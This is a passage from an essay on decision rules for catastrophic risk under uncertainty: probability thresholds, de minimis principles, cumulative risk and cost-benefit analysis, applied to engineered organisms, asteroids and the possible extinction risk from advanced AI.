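Which midpoint is better depends on what the range means. If the two ends come from equally likely rival theories, the probability of catastrophe is half of 0.01% plus half of 10%, which is the arithmetic midpoint. The geometric midpoint has no such justification here. It appeals because it stops one pessimist from dominating the result, but it still lets one optimist do so. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.01% to 0.000001% leaves the arithmetic midpoint at about 5% but cuts the geometric midpoint from about 0.3% to 0.003%.

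In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says, half in jest, that he arrived at a 2% probability that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. He took the geometric mean of roughly 50%, which his friends who worry about AI would consider sane, and roughly 0.1%, which his other friends would. The arithmetic mean of the two figures is about 25%. If the threshold *t* were 10%, the choice of mean would decide whether to act.

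### What would justify using the top of the range

The best reason for using the top is the one that also favours delay: a government can lift a mistaken ban, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This reasoning assumes that the ban really is reversible, and that it doesn't expose people to a comparable danger. (Someone who always prepares for the worst case, as maximin requires, would choose the top anyway.)

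If official estimates of danger have usually been too low, that is another reason to lean towards the upper end of the range. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the motives for precaution that authorities have often disregarded early warnings, and that serious damage followed which timely action could have avoided. But to judge whether estimates have usually been too low, one would also need to know how many equally credible warnings came to nothing.

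Anyone who compares the highest reasonable estimate with the threshold also has to say what makes an estimate reasonable. If no reason is required, anyone can bring about a ban by claiming that the probability is 10%. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* raises a similar problem for a proposal never to create AI systems whose consciousness is uncertain. Some people are confident that present language models aren't conscious and others aren't sure, so they disagree about which systems count as uncertain. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may also disagree about the highest reasonable estimate.

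Policymakers considering a moratorium can defensibly use the highest estimate of the probability of catastrophe if it rests on a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen and the ban can be reversed without unacceptable losses. If either condition fails, the argument that nobody can bound the risk is much weaker.

### Carter and Peterson's two puzzles

A threshold norm specifies how probable a catastrophe must be before people act, but not how good their evidence for that probability must be. Carter and Peterson illustrate this with two projects that threaten a species of salmon. Somebody might know for certain that one project has a 30% chance of wiping out the species, but have only a weakly justified belief that the other has an 80% chance. It isn't obvious which project needs restricting more.

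One puzzle is whether the standard of evidence for precaution should depend on the stakes. Most defenders of precaution think a regulator should need less evidence before acting when the feared damage is worse. If the standard is the same for all damage, they can't explain why catastrophes deserve special treatment. But if it varies with severity, somebody has to judge severity, and the parties disagree. For example, an environmental regulator in Alaska may regard the loss of a salmon species as grave, while a construction company regards it as minor.

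Carter and Peterson consider three ways to settle whose judgement counts, and reject all of them:

- If damage counts as severe whenever anyone regards it as severe, nearly all damage will, and the standard of evidence becomes far too low.
- If everyone's judgement has equal weight, the average hardly changes from case to case, because developers always play the damage down and regulators always play it up.
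- If the regulator's judgement counts in some situations and the company's in others, someone still needs a rule for telling the situations apart.

This puzzle is less of a problem for precaution about human extinction than for precaution about salmon, because extinction would kill the developer too, and most developers would consider that a serious loss. People will still disagree about how severe extinction would be, since some count billions of future lives and others count only the living, but both groups will want a low standard of evidence. The parties' interests will still influence their estimates of what would be lost under a ban.

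The other puzzle concerns uncertainty about the probability itself. Suppose a toxicologist estimates that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving someone cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that her estimate is correct. Nobody should ignore the risk on that basis. Yet if a regulator multiplies the two figures, he gets

0.01 × 10^−9 = 10^−11,

and the risk appears to shrink because the toxicologist is unsure of it. Carter and Peterson note that one could multiply the probability that the substance is *safe* instead, which gives the desired result, but they see no principled reason for doing so.

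There is a better calculation, the same one that the microbiologist used for her soil bacterium. The regulator shouldn't stop at the 1% of cases in which the estimate is right. He has to add the other 99%. If the chance of cancer in those cases is one in a thousand, the total is

0.01 × 10^−9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001,

or about a million times the original estimate. Doubt about the estimate now raises the risk, as it should, so the paradox as Carter and Peterson state it seems to come from an incomplete sum. A real difficulty remains, though. To complete the sum, the regulator needs a probability for the cases in which the toxicologist is wrong, and under deep uncertainty that is the figure nobody can justify.

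He could avoid combining the two quantities by setting a separate limit for each. Suppose he ignores a risk only if he estimates it at below one in a billion and is at least 95% sure of the estimate. He would then ignore a risk of just under one in a billion if he were 95.1% sure of the estimate, but not a risk of one in a trillion if he were 94.9% sure, even though the second risk is almost a thousand times smaller and he is nearly as sure of it. Carter and Peterson argue that any pair of separate limits will produce cases like this. They also ask why one should consider uncertainty about the estimate but not uncertainty about that uncertainty.

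Premise 3 in effect sets both kinds of limit, one on the probability and one on the evidence for it, so it has the same odd cases near those limits. These are tolerable in a legal rule, which has to set a cutoff somewhere, but they make the rule harder to defend as an account of what rationality requires.

### Whether small probabilities may be ignored

The idea of a probability threshold also has defenders outside the debate about precaution. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise a stranger could talk them out of their savings by promising an astronomical reward, since even a minute chance that he is honest would give his offer a high expected value. Monton says that people who always maximise expected utility would needlessly end up poor and close to death in such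 cases.

Proposals for the probability below which a risk can be ignored differ widely. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and sensible people ignore it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion and regards the choice as partly subjective. All of these are far below 1%, so a person who puts the danger from superintelligence at 10% can't use any of them to justify ignoring it. They matter to someone who has reduced the probability to one in a million and is deciding whether to reduce it further.

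Ignoring all improbable outcomes doesn't work. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some enormous *N*, and pays that many dollars. The game is obviously worth playing, since the most one can lose is a dollar. But if *N* is large enough, every result is improbable enough to ignore, leaving no basis for a decision. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that the verdict depends on how one describes the possibilities, and that a person who excludes a possibility becomes indifferent to how bad it would be.

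One repair is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and disregard only the extremes at either end. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) formulate this version in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* and agree that it avoids the obvious failures. They argue, however, that every view of this kind has a drawback, which they illustrate with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 swaps the chance of receiving anything is below 1 in 10^21.

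There are three possible responses. One can accept all the swaps, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. One can refuse at some point to accept a tiny drop in probability, however much the prize increases, which they call timid. Or one can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The same choice arises for losses. A reckless person will accept almost any certain loss to avoid a minute chance of a sufficiently greater one, and precaution without a probability floor works the same way. Adding a floor makes one timid. If one danger's probability is just above the floor and another's is just below it, the second can never matter more, however many more victims it would have.

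Beckstead and Thomas give another reason to find timidity hard to accept. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and saves 1,000 lives if it is. An engineer can redesign it to save 10,000 lives when switched on, except for a 1% chance that it saves only 999. This is plainly an improvement, and she can make another by raising the usual figure to 100,000 and lowering the bad case to 998. After a thousand such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A person who prefers the original machine because 10% is more than 9.9% has to reject at least one of the improvements.

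*In Defence of Moderation*, by the philosopher Jacob Barrett, replies that some of these arguments defeat only crude versions of the moderate view, and that the others are equally a problem for people who let tiny probabilities count without limit. If he is right, the paradoxes don't force anyone to be reckless. But they also don't support the sharp line that a threshold norm needs.

### Low chances, low credences and abnormal events

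Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes two kinds of small probability. One is an objective chance, such as a lottery ticket's chance of winning. The other is a low credence that reflects uncertainty about how the world works, such as a 1-in-10,000 credence in a speculative theory of disaster. One defence of rounding down applies only to the speculative kind.

Defenders of precaution think that poor knowledge is a reason not to dismiss a danger. People who round small probabilities down to zero take nearly the opposite view. The two sides may have different mistakes in mind. Those who round down worry about inventing a figure for a possibility nobody has reason to believe in, while those who favour precaution worry about trusting a reassuring figure that rests on little evidence. Both worries are legitimate, and neither the size of an estimate nor its uncertainty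 shows which one applies.

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to do without a probability limit. He would ignore a risk if the event would be sufficiently abnormal, meaning roughly that it would need a special explanation if it happened. A particular ticket is very unlikely to win the lottery, but its win would need no special explanation, whereas the collapse of a sound bridge would.

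In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object that changing the limit doesn't fix the problem with ignoring possibilities. Their example is a risk analyst who must rank playground paints by their danger to health. If two paints differ only in a possibility that the rule excludes, the analyst must rank them equally, even though one is safer in that possibility and no worse in any other. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers their objections and outlines some modifications.

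Applying Smith's distinction between normal and abnormal events to a new technology would probably reproduce the existing dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares would call a catastrophe from superintelligence the normal outcome, and their critics would call it abnormal.

### Splitting a risk into parts

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection to the de minimis principle is that a person can stay below its threshold by dividing a large risk into small ones.

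Suppose a chemical gives every person who lives near it a one-in-a-million chance of death, and 5,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide separately whether to allow it. In any one town, the chance that somebody dies is about 0.1%, and the council ignores it. Across all five million people, the chance of at least one death is above 99%. If councils apply the principle town by town, they ignore a death that is almost certain to happen somewhere. To avoid this, a regulator would have to apply the principle to the whole population over time and account for every other chemical that people will introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody with ordinary powers of prediction can do that.

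The objection also weakens the most modest defence of cutoffs. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, concludes that cutoffs have no basis in a moral theory for ideal decision-makers and at best save time for officials who can't analyse everything. He adds that no one has worked out which cutoffs save enough effort to be worth the errors. But a cutoff saves no effort if using it correctly requires an inventory of every risk a society will ever run. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) reports a reply from two defenders of the principle, Aven and Seif, that it is still useful for handling risk in practice.

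Human extinction would happen to everyone at once, so dividing the population makes no difference, but an assessor can still divide the risk by cause. Ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.5%, all fall below a *t* of 1%, but their combined probability is 4.9%. An assessor can easily avoid this mistake by combining the routes before comparing the total with *t*, but dividing the risk by *decision* is harder to prevent.

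Stefánsson proves that both of his ways of limiting precaution face a problem here, provided their supporters sometimes accept a little more catastrophic risk for a large enough benefit. Suppose a government overlooks differences in risk smaller than half a percentage point. It accepts an extra 0.1 points in return for cheaper energy, then another 0.1 for better medicines, and after five such trades the risk has risen by 0.5 points. The government must now prefer its starting position to its present one, although it judged each step at least as good as the last, so its preferences are circular.

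A fixed floor avoids the circularity, but a regulator using one may find each chemical on a list acceptable and approval of the whole list unacceptable, even if the chemicals don't interact. To be safe, she would have to consider every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval in a single decision, which Stefánsson observes isn't feasible.

### One more launch

Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that risks grave enough to call for precaution typically build up over time, so a precautionary principle is effective only if it governs a sequence of choices. The paper also argues that applying the principle to a sequence invites the procrastination it was supposed to prevent.

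One reason is that thresholds are vague. When a society is close to the line, no single further act seems to take it across. The other reason is that people tend to disregard risks they have already survived. Suppose *t* is 1% for a series of launches, and each launch has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten launches bring the total risk to about 1%. If nothing goes wrong, the society looks only at the next ten, which together carry a risk of no more than 1%, and approves them too. If it continues this way for 700 launches, it will have respected its threshold at every review, but the series as a whole will have had about a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

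To stop after ten launches, it would have to count the risks it has already survived and refuse an eleventh launch that is no more dangerous than the first. Thoma seems right that a principle can't limit the total risk unless it counts past risks, though many people would find that refusal arbitrary.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies the objection to bans on AI. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the probability of extinction, so no single decision triggers the precautionary principle. If a government considers all such decisions together, the principle probably recommends caution. The principle does not determine which view to take. Given how politicians have treated climate change, she expects them to judge each decision separately, so she doubts that precaution will lead to a ban.

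Her argument covers slow dangers as well as sudden ones. Before a financial crisis, no single bank's decision to hold less cash looks dangerous, and the system withstands shocks for years. It becomes fragile only once many banks hold less cash. She thinks AI could weaken political, economic and military institutions in a similar way as more organisations come to depend on it. In that case, the possible harm would grow more severe over time as well as more likely.

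Vredenburgh goes further and says that on the narrow view the principle is likely to *require* developing the technology, because the benefit is significant and the added risk is small. That overstates the case, because a threshold norm requires nothing until it is triggered. The reason to go ahead would have to come from some other rule, such as cost-benefit analysis, which could include the cumulative risk.

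### The Faust parameter

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson calls his threshold for AI the "Faust parameter", meaning the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 2%. Readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. When pressed, he also gave about 2% as the chance that the present race to build AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity.

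Häggström, writing shortly before OpenAI released its model GPT-5, declines to state a Faust parameter of his own, except that it lies far above 10^−30 and far below the double-digit percentages at which he puts the current risk. He warns against applying any such figure to one model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for every competitor's model. After 35 independent releases at 2% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

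1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 0.51, or about 51%.

The 51% figure assumes that the risks are independent. If every model shared the same hidden flaw, so that either all of them were lethal or none was, the total risk would stay at 2%, and surviving the first release would show that the others were safe. Real models fall between these two cases. Successive systems share much of their design and training, so a good record is some evidence that the next one is safe, but each new system can also do things its predecessors couldn't. The 51% illustrates what a per-release threshold permits and isn't a forecast.

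### Applying the threshold to whole programmes

The natural reply to Thoma, Vredenburgh and Häggström is that the norm should govern a whole programme of activity. A government would set *t* for the whole series and divide it among the individual activities, like the regulator with a thousand projects to approve. If *t* is 2%, each of 35 equally risky releases may carry a risk of about 0.06%. This also fits Aaronson's definition, since he was describing a risk accepted once for a very large prize, not a risk accepted for each product.

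The reply works best when the boundary of the programme isn't arbitrary, which is arguably true of superintelligence. The danger people fear comes from reaching a certain level of capability, and many small steps lead there, so it makes sense to assess the steps together.

In other cases the boundary is open to dispute. A company will want its products assessed separately, while its critics will want the whole industry assessed together. If the programme is "all new technology", its total risk may well exceed 1% whatever any one firm does, and the norm would then forbid harmless inventions along with dangerous ones. The length of the programme also matters, because an activity with a constant risk of 0.01% a year has a cumulative risk that stays below 1% for a century and then exceeds it.

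A wider boundary also includes more benefits. A 1% chance of catastrophe might be far too great a risk for a slightly better chatbot, but some people would accept it for a programme that promised to end most disease. A supporter of a fixed threshold must either treat both cases alike or let *t* depend on the promised benefits.

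## The case for weighing expected benefits against expected losses

Many economists and some philosophers let the threshold depend on the benefits from the start. They think ignorance calls for no special rule. In their view, a decision-maker should estimate the probability of a catastrophe as best she can, multiply it by the loss, and compare the result with the benefits if the activity goes well. She doesn't need to know whether anyone can demonstrate a bound on the risk. They therefore reject premise 3, though many still support strict precautions.

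### The break-even probability

Let *B* be the gain from proceeding if no catastrophe follows, and *L* the loss if one does, both measured against a ban. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, proceeding has an expected value of

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*,

and the ban has an expected value of zero. The two are equal when *p* reaches the break-even probability,

p* = B / (B + L).

Suppose a firm has engineered a soil bacterium and expects a safe release to save farmers $10 billion in fertiliser. Releasing it is better than a ban if the expected loss from a catastrophe is smaller than the expected savings, and a ban is better if the expected loss is larger.

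| Gain from a safe release | Loss from a catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $90 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | $990 billion | 1% |
| $10 billion | $100 trillion | 0.01% |
| $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 1% |

The microbiologist put the probability of disaster at 0.1% and her colleague put it at 2%. If the release would bring $10 billion in benefits, both would approve it when the potential loss is $90 billion. They would disagree if the loss were $990 billion, and both would refuse if it were $100 trillion.

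This threshold follows from the stakes, so no one can choose it independently. Someone who sets a threshold of 1% for every catastrophe is in effect claiming that every catastrophe is 99 times as bad as the activity is good. Read this way, Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% implies that losing humanity would be 49 times as bad as getting answers to its greatest questions would be good.

Ignorance can still matter indirectly, because people can sometimes reduce it. Take the third row, where a release now would be a mistake: a 0.1% chance of losing $100 trillion costs about $100 billion in expectation, ten times the gain. But suppose a trial in a sealed plot full of wild relatives would show which account of the bacterium is right. The microbiologist is 99% confident that it will die out. If the trial proves her right, the remaining risk of 1 in 100,000 costs $1 billion, and the release is worth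 about $9 billion on balance. If the trial proves her wrong, the firm gives up. Waiting for the result is therefore worth about

0.99 × $9 billion ≈ $8.9 billion,

less the cost of the trial and the delay, whereas a permanent ban is worth nothing. So an expected-value calculation can favour a moratorium, but only if people expect to learn something that could change the decision.

### Posner's method

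Richard Posner, an American federal judge and law professor, wanted to use cost-benefit analysis even where nobody had a reliable probability. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) uses a method he calls "inverse cost-benefit analysis", which the legal scholar Edward Parson describes in *The Big One* (2007), a review of the book. If a disaster has an annual probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, a yearly precaution that costs *E* and removes the whole risk is worth buying when *p* × *L* exceeds *E*, or equivalently when *p* is above *E*/*L*. Posner divides what society spends each year on guarding against a disaster by what the disaster would cost. If the real annual probability is clearly higher than the result, society is spending too little.

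Asteroids are his clearest case. In the early 2000s governments spent about $4 million a year on detecting them. Posner considered an asteroid two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people, and valued each life at $2 million, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. The implied probability is

$4 million / $3 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 750 million.

The estimated annual probability of such a strike was about 1 in 250,000, some 3,000 times higher. Even if both figures are very rough, more telescopes would be worth the money.

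The cost of a ban is the benefit that people forgo, so when *L* is much larger than *B*, Posner's ratio nearly equals the break-even probability. A government that gives up $10 billion to prevent a loss of $100 trillion is acting as if the probability of that loss were at least 1 in 10,000.

Parson points out that the method ignores how well a precaution works. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however likely the disaster. If a ban removes only half the risk because some developers carry on elsewhere, the probability of disaster needed to justify the ban roughly doubles.

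It is also unclear which costs to count. Posner set $2 billion of annual American biodefence research against a bioterrorist attack costing $1 quadrillion, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objects that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect people from such an attack. Adding them raises the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which makes it much less obvious that Americans spend too little.

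Martin and Pindyck (2014) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes cannot rely on simple cost-benefit analysis of each one separately. If five precautions each cost 30% of national income, each might be worth taking on its own, but the society could not afford all five.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction a society should accept in return for what advanced AI might bring. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Expected well-being is *U*₀ without AI and *U*₁ if AI succeeds, and extinction counts as zero. The most risk worth taking is then

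1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

This is the break-even formula again, with *B* = *U*₁ − *U*₀ and *L* = *U*₀.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so there is no limit to how much better off people can become. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. Jones sets the scale so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as it roughly is in the United States. Well-being in the United States today is then 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.

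A jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of 1/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, and allowing for this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. The table gives the largest acceptable risk for each case.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
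| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing because a γ of exactly 1 implies that a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Posner had already reached a view close to the results in the lower rows without using a model. He argued that people in rich countries gain little from consuming more, so further wealth is unlikely to outweigh an increase in catastrophic risk.

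Longer lives change the result because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. Someone who expects to live 200 years instead of 100 gains more years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. On these numbers, the economic case for risking extinction is weak unless AI also prevents a great many deaths.

In the model, a 10% chance that everybody dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think the first is worse, and on their view all the figures for acceptable risk would be lower.

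The same reasoning supports measures well short of a ban. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

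### Bostrom on people who would otherwise die

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to make human extinction an academic subject, so his recent tolerance for risk surprised many readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it gives them more expected life than never launching it if

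(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *p* is below 97.1%. In the terms of the break-even formula, *B* is 1,360 years and *L* is 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 20/(20 + 40), or 33.3%.

These limits are averages over people with very different interests. If the gain is 20 extra years of life, someone with five years left breaks even at an 80% risk, and someone with sixty left breaks even at 25%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from speed than the young and comfortable, so he thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

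The simple formula also treats a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying at once as a fair bet. Bostrom concedes that few people would take it, and his later models let extra years count for less. Even without that change, discounting the future at 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%, because 40 years of expected life are then worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth about 33. So when the danger is 50% and research can't reduce it, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching at once if future years aren't discounted, and never launching if they are.

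A more serious limitation is that the 97% comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. Most proposed bans are moratoriums, and when the alternative is a moratorium, *B* is only what people lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die a day, so roughly 620 million, or 8% of the people now alive, would die during a ten-year moratorium. If research during those years made superintelligence completely safe, the survivors would still get their 1,400 years, and launching now would be better only if the present risk were below about 7%.

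In Bostrom's models of delay, the best wait depends on how fast safety research progresses. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year and nobody discounts the future, the best wait is 9.4 years when the risk starts at 50%, eight months when it starts at 20%, and zero when it starts at 5%. These waits are probably too short, because his models give everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual rate, and so overstate how many people would die during a brief delay. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

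Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Expected-value reasoning can account for the first objection by changing the values of *B* and *L*, but not the second, which concerns who may impose the risk, however favourable the odds.

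### Counting future generations

Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has yet to be born. Their inclusion can change the answer enormously. Bostrom once estimated, conservatively, that 10^16 people could still live on earth. Suppose each of them would live for 70 years with or without superintelligence. Extinction would then cost about 7 × 10^17 years of life, while the eight billion people alive today would still gain only about 1.1 × 10^13 years from a successful launch. The break-even probability is

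1.1 × 10^13 / (7 × 10^17) ≈ 0.0016%,

or about 1 in 64,000, instead of 97%.

If superintelligence also lengthened future lives, giving more weight to the future would increase the gain as well as the loss. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and AI making consumption infinite, that extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The lower death rate makes the population larger in every later century, and with little discounting those extra lives outweigh almost everything else.

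That second result assumes that without AI the death rate would never fall, which is implausible over thousands of years of medicine. If people could extend their lives another way, or build a safer AI a century later, most of the gain would still be available after a ban, so it wouldn't belong in *B*. Future generations would then lose very little from a delay, but they would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

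Some supporters of cost-benefit analysis would rather leave distant generations out of government policy. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot adopt a policy of counting those generations fully, because it would require reducing the risk of catastrophe even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

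### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

Häggström works out what happens if a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000.

He calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If 10^16 future people also count, the expected toll is ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. With the much larger populations that might settle other galaxies, even a probability of 10^−30 can give an expected toll in the trillions.

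He gives the 8,000 serious weight but doesn't think that figure alone is enough to forbid the risk, because decision theorists still dispute whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. The calculation must also include the benefits. If the model were a medical system that would save 100,000 lives, a one-in-a-million risk would pass the test if only present people counted. If the sum also included 10^16 future people, the expected loss would exceed the benefit by a factor of about 100,000.

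Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities could keep the largest losses from dominating the comparison, but it has the drawbacks already described. Otherwise, the verdict may depend on speculation about how many people will live in the distant future.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that an expected loss can be infinite even without assuming an infinite harm at the start. *Uncertainty* (Farber 2012) explains how doubt about the shape of a probability distribution leads towards that result.

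The argument begins with doubt about the standard deviation of a bell curve, as Taleb and colleagues' food-system example does. An outcome more than five standard deviations worse than average has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million if a scientist knows the standard deviation, but about 1 in 270 if she has to estimate it from only four observations. The curve she should use therefore has a fat tail, even if the true one is thin. More data help, but they can't include disasters far outside past experience.

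Under the usual assumptions about risk aversion, each further dollar lost does more harm as people approach destitution, and the harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The expected loss is still finite if the distribution of losses has a thin tail, because the probabilities shrink faster than the harms grow, but it may be infinite if the tail is fat. For example, if every disaster ten times worse is only five times less likely, each one adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total never stops growing.

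If the loss *L* is infinite, the break-even probability is zero. Taleb and colleagues get this result by treating ruin as infinitely bad, whereas Weitzman derives it from ignorance about the tail. His theorem is therefore the best argument within expected-value theory that ignorance can justify drastic precaution.

The theorem may apply too broadly, though. Econlib (2016) quotes the journalist Ronald Bailey, who asks why nobody applies it to the chance that bad government policy will wreck civilisation. If a ban and its absence both have infinite expected losses, comparing those losses gives no reason to choose either.

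The economist William Nordhaus attacked the assumption of limitless risk aversion. According to Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction?*, Nordhaus showed that this assumption implies the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That values the loss at $10^24, about ten billion times what the world produces in a year. Bailey adds that humanity spends about $4 million a year on asteroids. But Posner used the same figure to show that governments spend too little, so it is weak evidence of how much they should spend.

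A simpler reply is that the possible loss is finite. If everybody dies, the loss at Jones's $10 million per life is $80 quadrillion, so an activity worth $1 trillion breaks even when its probability of killing everyone is about 1 in 80,000. This reply requires a lower limit on well-being, unlike the ceiling in Jones's model, which limits how much people can gain.

The lower limit makes the expected loss finite, but the result still depends largely on where someone decides to end the list of disasters. In the example where each disaster adds twice as much as the one before, the worst disaster on the list contributes about half of the total expected loss.

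### Whether a best credence means anything

All these calculations need a value for *p*, and small changes in it can reverse the conclusion. In a simpler version of Jones's model, AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. With γ at 1, the best plan is to use it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the best plan is never to use it. Jones says he made both figures up, and nobody could claim to know whether the annual risk is 1% or 2%.

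Posner's calculation for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which some people feared could convert the earth into a small ball of exotic matter, had the same result. Leaving that danger aside, he estimated that the project's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million. He put the loss of the earth at $600 trillion and its annual probability at 1 in 10 million. Ten years of operation therefore carried an expected loss of about $500 million, so the collider failed the cost-benefit test by about $100 million.

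Scientists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had put the upper limit on the risk at 1 in 500 million. With that figure, the expected loss is only $10 million, and the collider's expected benefits exceed it. But Posner had valued each life at $50,000. Parson notes that a conventional value would multiply the loss by 40 to 100, to between $400 million and $1 billion, so the project would at best break even. He concludes that such numbers help to frame the decision but can't settle it.

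Defenders of expected value answer that refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because a government still has to permit the activity or forbid it. Suppose the expected benefits equal the expected losses when the probability of catastrophe is 1%. A government that permits the activity then acts as if it thought the probability was below 1%. Defenders say it should state its credence openly so that others can criticise it. This is a good argument for stating a figure when there are some grounds for it, but it doesn't show that every decision reveals a credence, since a government that simply avoids the worst outcome can choose without one.

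Disagreement about *p* matters only when the break-even probability lies between the rival figures. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) runs its model with a 75% probability of an AI catastrophe and again with 25%. Both are far above the 4.9% that Jones would accept for faster growth alone, so the risk is too high at either figure. But his limit is 29% for an AI that also halves the death rate, so he would accept the risk at 25% and reject it at 75%.

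Cheap precautions are worth their cost even if the probability of catastrophe is low, so people whose estimates of that probability differ by orders of magnitude can often agree to take them. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* finds that even the fairly low estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament would justify high spending, if effective measures exist. A ban on a valuable technology costs much more, so the probability needed to justify it is higher and more likely to fall in the range where experts disagree.

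## Rules for choosing when probabilities cannot be given

Some decision theorists think that a regulator who faces two rival estimates shouldn't settle on a single probability, because she would be making it up. They offer rules that work without one. To see how these rules differ, suppose that releasing the engineered soil bacterium would save farmers $10 billion if it is safe and cost $990 billion if it causes a catastrophe. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then 1%. The microbiologist puts the probability at 0.1%, her colleague puts it at 2%, and nobody can narrow the range.

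At a probability *p*, releasing the bacterium has an expected value of 10 − 1,000*p* billion dollars, which is a gain of $9 billion at 0.1% and a loss of $10 billion at 2%. A ban removes both the danger and the farmers' savings, so it again counts as zero.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. The worst result of a release is the loss of the world's cereals, and the worst result of a ban is that farmers keep paying for fertiliser, so maximin favours the ban. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, without probabilities or dollar figures.

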